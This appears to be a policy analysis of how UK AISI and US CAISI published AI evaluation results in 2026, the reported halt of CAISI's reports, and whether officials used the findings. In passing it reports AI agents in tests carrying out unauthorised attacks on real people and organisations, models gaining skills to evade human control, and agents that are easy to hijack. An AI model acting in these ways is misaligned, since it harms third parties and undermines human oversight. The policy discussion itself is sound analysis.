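Frequent posts solve this problem only for the subjects they cover. AISI's 2026 posts on capability trends are almost all about cyber. The blog lists no update to the chemistry and biology exams, the hour-long software tasks or the self-replication series, so the latest public figures on those are for models from 2025. The October posts on biology covered safeguards and rebuilding specialised tools, and did not extend the earlier charts.

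AISI's posts also favour dramatic results. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each got their own evaluation after large jumps in cyber ability, but a model that showed no progress might not get one. A regular series would include uneventful results too, which readers need to judge whether a jump is unusual. The posts are hard to combine into one series because AISI has used different token budgets and success levels.

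The yearly report is better for comparing how different risks develop. A minister deciding whether to spend more on biosecurity or network defence can't get that comparison from a post about a single model. The yearly schedule also gives AISI time to check results and explain their limits. Figures on safeguards and emotional dependence on chatbots may not need updating every few months.

AISI could keep both formats and update the data behind the Trends Report's main charts every quarter. METR already maintains a public page of time horizons and updates it as it tests new models. AISI could do the same without naming anyone, as long as it used the same tasks and settings for each update and marked any changes. This would take much less work than a full report, and readers would no longer have to rely on the 2025 numbers.

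## The 2026 order to stop publishing in the United States

AISI published more often in 2026, but CAISI stopped. Its last known assessment of a model, on Kimi K3, came out on 23 July, six weeks after Trump administration officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports. Nobody has published that instruction, and the evidence for the main events varies in quality:

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
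|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the instruction to pause | Unnamed people |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its GLM-5.2 assessment | NIST's website |
| 20 July | CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigns | Commerce Department statement |
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI publish their Kimi K3 assessment | NIST's website |
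| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna asks why the administration blocked CAISI's reports | Published letter |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing | The agency's own reporting |
| 8 November | The same story reports that the center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### What the executive order covers

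The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), did not itself direct CAISI to stop publishing, and it doesn't mention CAISI or its reports. It assigns the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian government networks, to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director.

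The order tells these agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, and readers disagree about which determination that is. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, thinks it includes the decision to share. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it is the decision that a model is a "covered frontier model", the label for models that the government wants to examine before release. The federation's reading fits the wording better because the order uses "determine" for the covered-model threshold and not for sharing. On either reading, the order doesn't forbid CAISI to publish its own unclassified results.

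The classified test also covers only cyber abilities, so the order gives no obvious reason to withhold CAISI's results on mathematics, biology safeguards or political censorship.

### The reported instruction

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the executive order. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports* (Hsiao, 2026) gives a similar account but relies on the same Journal story, so it is not independent confirmation.

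White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The Journal also reported a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may have been a reason for the instruction, alongside security.

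If the pause was to last only until the administration had carried out the order, it should have been short. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the classified test and the voluntary framework for access to models. CBS News reports that the White House finished the framework in August. But in November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about it.

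### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. The assessment included cyber scores for named American models with their filters off. A pause for security reasons would probably have stopped this kind of result first.

The assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later and contained only cyber results. This time, UK AISI and CAISI described the leading American models as a group instead of naming them. They may have become more cautious, or they may have been keeping a preliminary report short. They updated the report on 12 August.

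CAISI does not appear to have published another model assessment by early December. The Associated Press report supports this, and so does the center's page on NIST's website, which still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news after the center's name changed in the autumn.

#### Chinese and American models

Neither summary of the Journal's report limits the instruction to American models. An instruction covering only separate assessments of American models would have stopped very little, since CAISI's last known one, on OpenAI's o1, was published in December 2024. Yet both assessments published after the instruction were of Chinese models. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials exempted Chinese models, approved these two individually, or let CAISI finish work it had already planned.

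Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, thought CAISI was publishing too little about Chinese models as well. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he complained mainly that CAISI's latest assessments left out propaganda and censorship, which its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had covered. He also asked why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September.

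Khanna pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. But the plan calls for publishing the evaluations "as appropriate", so the department could answer that publication was no longer appropriate. The omission may also have nothing to do with the June instruction, since the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, was a quick set of cyber tests.

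Budd wrote to the White House about the halt in June. The Associated Press writes that "Congress" began asking about it in August, but Khanna's letter came from a single member of the minority party.

### What NIST still publishes

In late July, NIST started a separate testing programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for tests on data they haven't seen, in a closed environment. In the first three tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and more are planned. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* reports that testing was due to begin in the summer and run in four phases.

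AITE could replace CAISI's useful role as a neutral scorer on private questions, but not its assessments of hacking, safeguards or the gap between Chinese and American models. Participation in AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline, whereas CAISI could download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. AITE might produce a trend series if it runs the same tasks for several years, but its first subjects have little to do with the dangers that CAISI was measuring.

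NIST also continues to publish guidance on testing AI. On 7 August it released a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), and took comments until 6 October. Such guidance helps other organisations run better tests, but it doesn't include public results for any frontier model.

### The case for secrecy

No official appears to have publicly explained the pause. According to Gizmodo, the Journal linked it to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the executive order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

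Cyber scores can be sensitive. If CAISI announced that an unreleased model could take over a company's network, foreign spies would learn whose model was worth stealing. Detailed results for different kinds of attack could also help criminals choose a model. And if American agencies use the same models for their own operations, other governments might be able to infer some of those agencies' capabilities from the scores.

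Withholding CAISI's results conceals little about models already on sale, though. AISI had published detailed cyber results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April and May. ExploitBench is public, so a rival can run it on any model it can use, although the filters on an ordinary account may lower the score. Secrecy conceals more about unreleased models, classified tests and safeguard weaknesses that a company hasn't yet fixed.

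The security argument is weakest for Chinese open-weight models. Anyone, including attackers, can download and test one. Publishing a model's weaknesses may help its Chinese developer fix them, but it also warns American companies considering the model.

### The case for publishing

Budd (2026) makes this last point in his letter of 26 June, which his office released on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argues that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's security flaws help researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also thinks published results strengthen the American companies and researchers who build and test AI.

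Budd supports the NSA's role and warns that foreign governments could steal American technology or tamper with models. He asks the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". That wording would allow CAISI to withhold dangerous details, but Budd doesn't propose a rule for deciding which details are dangerous.

The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, wants much faster publication. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, summarises the think tank's report on the security risks of Chinese AI. The report proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. CAISI took 31 days after release to publish its results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI and AISI took seven to publish their limited tests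 of Kimi K3. Three days might be enough to try known attacks on a model, but probably not to find and correct mistakes in the test setup. Still, the proposal shows that people who see Chinese AI as a serious threat can favour more publication.

Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes, as the dispute over CAISI's DeepSeek V4 evaluation showed.

### Would delay or anonymity be enough?

CAISI could delay publishing results when the danger is temporary. A jailbreak is most useful to attackers before the company fixes it, and an unreleased model's score is most sensitive before launch. A six-month delay would do little harm to a long-term trend line, but it would leave network defenders with outdated information.

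Leaving models unnamed gives less protection, because only a few American models lead in cyber ability at any time and readers can often guess which ones are in an unnamed group.

CAISI could combine the two methods by keeping the names and individual scores of American models secret for their first three months on sale. It could still publish its main result, the number of months by which Chinese models trail, because the American models it matched with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were about four to eight months older than the Chinese ones. Under this rule, the GLM-5.2 assessment would have lost some detail about the newest American models but kept its headline findings.

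Some material would have to stay secret permanently, such as classified test methods or instructions for making a weapon. CAISI's public assessments were mostly scores and general descriptions, so a short delay and temporary anonymity would have addressed most of the reported security concern. A complete halt went further than that concern required, at least for Chinese models.

### Why CAISI was easy to stop

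No law requires CAISI to publish its results. The instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models came from the AI Action Plan, a policy document that the White House can override. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law, as bills in Congress would do, would help insulate it from political influence. That would protect the center's existence, but officials could still tell it to withhold its test results unless the law also required publication.

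CAISI also had no long-serving director to resist the instruction. Fall, who took over after Collin Burns's removal in April, had been in the job for less than two months when the Journal's report appeared. Axios reported his resignation on 20 July, and the Commerce Department confirmed it. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. He had joined NIST only on 30 June, according to Quartz (2026), which also reported that the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The department had not done so by 8 November.

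Nobody has given a public reason for Fall's departure. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him. The department has confirmed only the resignation. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out three days after he left.

CAISI's budget was small and partly a temporary loan, which made the center still more dependent on the administration's goodwill. Officials outside the Commerce Department also had a say in its work. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and only sent Lutnick a copy. If the Associated Press's two sources are right, the center's officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement may leave no written record of who can delay or change a report, and without one Congress would find the arrangement hard to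 scrutinise.

In August the Commerce Department also weakened its general rules against political interference in science. A letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objects that the policy issued on 19 August dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, raised similar concerns in an October letter and named NIST among the department's important scientific bodies. Both letters are mainly about census and economic data, and neither mentions CAISI. The policy came ten weeks after the reported halt, so it can't have made the halt possible, but it removed commitments that NIST staff could have cited if officials later suppressed results.

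### Could the same happen to AISI?

AISI is part of a government department, so a British minister could give it a similar instruction. Its protection against this is mostly political. One of its senior officials also advises the prime minister, so the government may listen to AISI in a dispute about secrecy. But AISI's close work with the intelligence services could weaken that protection, since they have their own reasons to keep cyber results secret.

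So far, AISI has kept publishing. In July, while CAISI was reportedly under instructions to pause, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with named closed models and said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once its weights were public. AISI has promised regular editions of the Trends Report, which would make a halt more embarrassing for the government. But no date is set for the next edition, so ministers could delay it for a long time without openly breaking the promise.

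A fixed publication date would help. Britain already has stronger rules for its official statistics. Professional statisticians decide what to release and when, and they announce the dates in advance. AISI's director could have the same authority over the Trends Report. Ministers could still withhold a dangerous result, but they would have to record the decision and its expiry date. A parliamentary committee could review the decision, so Parliament would at least know that something had been withheld.

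British rules couldn't remove AISI's dependence on American companies. In September, AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days because of a White House request to those companies. The White House could also ask companies to share models only if AISI keeps the results secret. AISI could then still publish tests of open-weight models and of products on general sale, but not what it learned from unreleased or unfiltered versions.

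## Whether ministers and legislators used the reports

A government gives up little by delaying or stopping a public series if nobody in power relies on it. Ministers and legislators can use a report in at least three ways, and each leaves different evidence:

| Use | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Someone cites the report | Its name or one of its figures appears in a speech, letter or strategy |
| The report changes a document | A policy or bill differs from its earlier version, and someone involved attributes the change to a finding |
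| The report decides a case | Officials had a result before they ruled on a particular model, and a different result would have led to a different ruling |

Citations are the easiest evidence of a report's influence to find, but also the weakest. A legislator who already wants a treaty on AI will look for authorities who support one, and would probably have quoted somebody else if AISI had published nothing. Similarity between a report and a later policy is also weak evidence, because both may draw on the same news, experts or earlier plans.

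A finding can also have a large effect without leaving a public trace, because a minister who acts on a confidential briefing has no reason to cite anything.

### What the British government wanted from the Trends Report

The UK government said in its December 2025 press release that the report would give decision makers in Britain and abroad better data, but was "not intended to make policy recommendations". It said the report was also neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks. In the accompanying factsheet, however, the government promised to use the report to inform policy decisions and guide its work with AI developers.

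The Trends Report's influence is hard to trace because it made no recommendations. When a House of Commons select committee makes recommendations, the government normally replies within two months, so anyone can count how many it accepts. Leaving out recommendations probably helped AISI look neutral, but it also let ministers welcome the report without committing to anything.

The government was the first to use the figures politically. In its press release, it cited a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in the time needed to break safeguards, although the figure compares only two systems. It also reassured readers that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That was out of date by August 2026, when agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations.

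### Citations in Parliament

The House of Lords debated the control of advanced AI twice within six weeks of the report's publication. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January 2026 with a question about a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that AI systems might one day evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited this warning rather than AISI's test results, which had been published three weeks earlier.

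Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, quoted the Trends Report in the second debate, on 29 January. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, another site that carries parliamentary proceedings, he used it to argue for an international agreement on superintelligent AI. The passage he quoted is a warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst case and contains no test results. Hunt also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, so he would very likely have made the same argument without AISI.

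No speaker in that debate cited a figure from the report's capability charts, though speakers did cite other numbers, including researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction. The minister who replied, Baroness Lloyd of Effra (named in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)), said that AISI had tested more than 30 models, a measure of its activity rather than its findings. She presented this as a success of voluntary cooperation with companies, which the government thought was the best approach.

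Lord Tarassenko drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Because testing depended on voluntary agreements, he wanted the government to consult on giving AISI a legal basis and requiring companies to open their models to it. Lloyd did not commit to legislating. Peers could evidently cite AISI to support a treaty, new powers or no change at all.

Tarassenko thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable, and said he had reached this view after talking with colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. AISI's staff may have influenced this view more through conversation than through anything they published.

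An impartial briefing for peers by the House of Lords Library cites the Trends Report's finding that models are improving at some of the skills they would need to evade human control. This may be the most useful of the citations, because a briefing can reach many members who will never open the report, and because the finding comes from AISI's measurements.

Later exchanges in Parliament were mostly about AISI's powers and access:

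- On 20 May 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough. The minister pointed to existing regulation and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief.
- On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.
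- In another Lords answer, on superintelligence, a minister promised that AISI's findings would inform the regulators that already oversee AI in their own fields. Westminster Brief gives the answer, which names no particular finding.

These debates are only examples. A full search of written answers, committee reports and government strategies might find more specific uses of the report.

Timing alone also doesn't show that the Trends Report influenced a decision. In January, Lloyd put the budget of the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, at £15 million. By 19 February, two months after the report, it was £27 million. AISI linked the new total to partners joining the fund, and the December factsheet had already listed the project among the government's measures.

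### Newer tests take the report's place

By spring 2026, ministers who wanted evidence from AISI were using its newer cyber tests. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that AISI's evaluation of Mythos had made other countries keen to work with Britain. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as partners. In May, DSIT (2026) announced a pact with Australia and cited new AISI research on cyberattacks to explain why the work was urgent.

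The Trends Report was only four or five months old, but AISI had already replaced the report's cyber growth rate with a faster one. The newer posts were therefore more useful to a minister who wanted to convey urgency.

Neither statement proves that the tests led to the agreements. Kendall was promoting an institute her own department ran, and Australia already worked with AISI through an international network of testing bodies. Her account is still plausible because foreign governments may learn more from a published test than British ministers do.

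### The September speech and the October standards

Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, addressed the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree on a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Burnham planned to seek agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) lists two other announcements: an AI defence partnership with the United States and a centre to deal with disinformation.

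In news reports, Burnham's case rested on warnings and public concern. *Burnham*, in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that he urged governments to heed the AI industry's own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., adds that concern about AI safety had grown in the preceding weeks. These reasons suggest that the speech was not based on the Trends Report, although AISI may have briefed Burnham before he gave it.

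He also wanted the standards to guarantee transparency and access. AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days that same month, which could explain this part of the speech better than any trend in AI capabilities, but this is a guess.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham had by then given a seat at the cabinet table, gave a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He announced that AISI would help shape international technical standards and would publish its first thoughts that afternoon. Early in the speech he said the government had to take seriously the "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, though ten months earlier he had praised the Trends Report for replacing speculation with evidence.

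That afternoon, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it summarises as a view of the challenges facing frontier AI organisations and the technical practices they most urgently need. AISI doesn't name the evidence behind the paper in its summary, but judging by the dates, it is more likely to be AISI's later tests than the Trends Report. Two weeks earlier, AISI had published its results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, and it was still investigating its own August incident.

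Some of the work on best practice began before both the speech and the incident. Kendall had promised in April that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at a July meeting of the AI security institutes. AISI posted an update from that meeting, held in Seoul, on 23 July. The October document probably grew out of this technical work and the recent failures, and Burnham's G20 plan then gave it a diplomatic purpose. The Cabinet Office, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also published a wider package of security measures on 12 October, in their joint *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

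### The November letter

The best-documented case of AISI influencing policy began seven weeks later, on 29 November 2026, when the institute privately sent Burnham a four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026). The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of Commons select committee chairs, and published it that afternoon.

Liam Byrne, the MP who was questioning Burnham, published a transcript of the exchange in his post *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In its letter, AISI wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another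 warning from the letter, that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

New policy came with it. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and the aim of a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 year. He proposed four principles:

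- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the committee that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. This would give testers much closer access than AISI has had, but for now he was only asking companies to cooperate.

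He also said the initiative "has come from the AI Security Institute" and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Politicians rarely name their sources this directly, and this is the strongest evidence from either country that an institute's work helped change government policy.

In the letter, AISI was probably writing down what it had already told Burnham, in a form the government could publish. The letter itself probably didn't change the government's policy, because a government can't plan a new cabinet committee and an international compact in a day. The Prime Minister's Office mentions conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies over the preceding days, and Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated.

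Burnham had other reasons to act. A cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he suspected the attackers had used AI. He told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, a statistic about real attacks rather than test scores. Byrne also thought the principles echoed a report on AI safety that his committee had published two weeks earlier.

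The letter gave AISI's judgement about where current developments might lead, whereas the government had stressed that the Trends Report was not a prediction, and none of the report's main series measures how much AI speeds up AI development. Burnham evidently found AISI's judgement more useful than a chart of past scores, perhaps because a prime minister has to decide what to do next.

Burnham and his office left out some of AISI's caution. AISI called it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham told the committee that this prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they read as Burnham's own comment. His office's announcement then described him as warning of "a dangerous tipping point". People who read only the headlines would think AISI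 was more certain than it was.

The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to an extra £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It didn't give AISI's share, so the figure doesn't show how much the government values testing in particular.

### American debates about Chinese models

Members of Congress from both parties have cited CAISI's assessments of Chinese models, mostly to defend the assessments. Senator Budd, in a June letter, and Representative Khanna, in an August letter, used earlier findings on DeepSeek to argue that CAISI should publish more.

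The assessments were also directly relevant to the administration's decision on whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States. *Third AI leader out in a year*, an article by the American news site SAN, draws on Axios reporting to summarise the options that officials discussed. The Commerce Department could put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, after which Americans would need a licence to use their software. In 2025, two security offices considered issuing an advisory against Chinese models. The White House also considered letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

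CAISI had already published strong evidence for restrictions, including its finding that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were much easier to hijack than those built on American models. The finding may have helped officials who wanted restrictions, but officials who feared that restrictions would hold back innovation prevailed, and the administration dropped the proposals.

The argument restarted in July 2026 when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to SAN, the release alarmed some people in Silicon Valley and the White House. Its account of the dispute mentions Kimi K3's coding results on Arena, a private evaluation platform, but no CAISI assessment. It also reports that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with about $4 for similar American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models had made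 up over 30% of weekly American use since February, up from an average of 11% the year before.

CAISI's estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could not have settled the argument over restrictions. If the gap is six months, an official who favours restrictions can call it dangerously small, and an opponent can say it keeps America safely ahead. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had a separate objection. He thought the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a duopoly trying to eliminate open-source competition.

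### What H.R. 9363 would change

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the furthest Congress has gone towards giving such assessments a permanent role. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Transformer reports that the committee considered the bill in the last week of June.

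The center's duties would include assessing trends in AI development in the United States and in "foreign adversaries", which include China. It would compare the two sides' systems against capability milestones chosen by its director. CAISI already makes such comparisons, but the bill doesn't cite any of CAISI's assessments, and the AI Action Plan had already called for evaluations of Chinese models. So although the clause is good evidence that its drafters wanted the comparisons to continue, it only weakly suggests that a particular result had impressed them.

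The bill treats the public and Congress differently:

- The director "may" publish evaluations of American or foreign systems, but doesn't have to.
- The commerce secretary must send two congressional committees a report every year, including a comparison of American and adversaries' capabilities and a description of new ones that matter for security.
- Nobody may publish information that a company has given the center unless the company agrees.

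The reported pause of June 2026 would therefore have been legal under this bill. The center would still have had to give Congress a yearly comparison, and officials could not have stopped that simply by telling the center to publish less. The bill doesn't say whether that comparison would be public.

The consent rule could also make the published record even more one-sided. The center can test a Chinese open-weight model by downloading it, so the developer provides nothing and has no say over publication. An American company that lends the center an unreleased model might argue that any test results come from information it provided, and refuse to let the center publish them. It is unclear from the text whether results count as the company's information.

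The House Science Committee text would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information from a company to regulate that company's related activities, and it would give the center no power to make or enforce rules. These limits would make companies more willing to cooperate, but they might also mean that a regulator who learned of a serious danger from a voluntary test could not act on that evidence.

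The bill would guarantee CAISI's director a place in any process the White House convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This could matter more than the publication rules, because CAISI's main weakness in 2026 was that other people made the decisions. The bill's $20 million a year would run from 2027 to 2032, but that whole section of the bill would expire five years after becoming law.

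The larger Great American AI Act would go further by moving the center out of NIST and having it license private organisations to audit AI models, according to Transformer's description of the draft. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the company's strongest models. SAN reports that the department cited national security. CAISI belongs to the same department and exists partly to measure dangers to national security, so this is the case where one would most expect officials to have based their decision on its results.

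CAISI seems to have had results in time. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence, and attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

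The list of participants supports this view. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first response to Mythos, and Fall was not one of them. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and Transformer doesn't mention any new test result as a reason for their change of position.

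This evidence is limited because CAISI's results are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the order matched them. The ban also came a few days after the test, as one would expect if the test had prompted it, and officials could have read CAISI's findings without inviting Fall to their meetings. But a capability test can't explain why the same officials soon wanted access to the same models restored. CAISI most likely supplied some of the facts in a dispute that others settled on political and commercial grounds.

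### Little influence or private influence

The reports rarely appear in public decisions, perhaps because the findings matter little to politicians, or because ministers hear them privately first, so publication changes little. AISI has confirmed that before December 2025 it shared its results mainly within government and with companies, which supports part of the second explanation. Ministers could have heard in 2024 that a model had beaten experts on the biology exam, more than a year before the Trends Report charted it.

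The explanations lead to different predictions. Governments would sometimes act on private findings before anything is published if those findings influence them, but politicians would ignore private briefings too if the findings themselves matter little.

Burnham's announcements in November 2026 support the idea that the institutes influence governments privately, because he acted on advice that the public had not yet seen and named AISI as a source. The Mythos and Fable decision is evidence against this in the United States, where CAISI's results were also private but apparently had little influence. The difference may be due to each institute's access to decision-makers. AISI has an adviser to the prime minister among its senior staff, while CAISI's head was not among the officials Politico named in the Mythos discussions.

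Even in Britain, private findings didn't quickly produce laws. According to Westminster Brief, one peer complained in the January debate that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill. During those 18 months, AISI's tests showed models overtaking experts in chemistry and rapidly improving at hacking. Ministers may have responded less visibly. Lloyd told the Lords that AISI shares its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the NCSC and other security bodies, and much of what those bodies do with it would be secret.

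Publication seems to matter most to people who don't receive the results privately. Hunt, Budd and Khanna, who cited specific published findings or passages, were all legislators without government posts, and the Lords Library writes for such legislators. Ministers more often mentioned AISI's reputation, its access to models or its latest test. This fits fairly well with the explanation that ministers get results privately, because people who already have the results don't need to quote the public version. Legislators can't use evidence they haven't seen to question a policy, so governments have a reason to keep publishing even if ministers learn nothing new.

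Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that policy often stays still for a long time, then changes quickly after something frightening happens. Britain in November 2026 fits this description. AISI had spent three years building up tests and staff before a wave of cyberattacks and industry warnings made its advice urgent. Counting citations in a quiet month would have missed the value of that preparation. But if political attention depends on events, a yearly report may be badly out of date by the time politicians look for it.

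Two upcoming publications should provide more evidence. The British government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, and AISI is due to publish details of its proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Outsiders will be able to trace a policy back to a measurement if either document bases a deadline or a safety requirement on a named test result, but not if it only refers to AISI's expertise in general terms.
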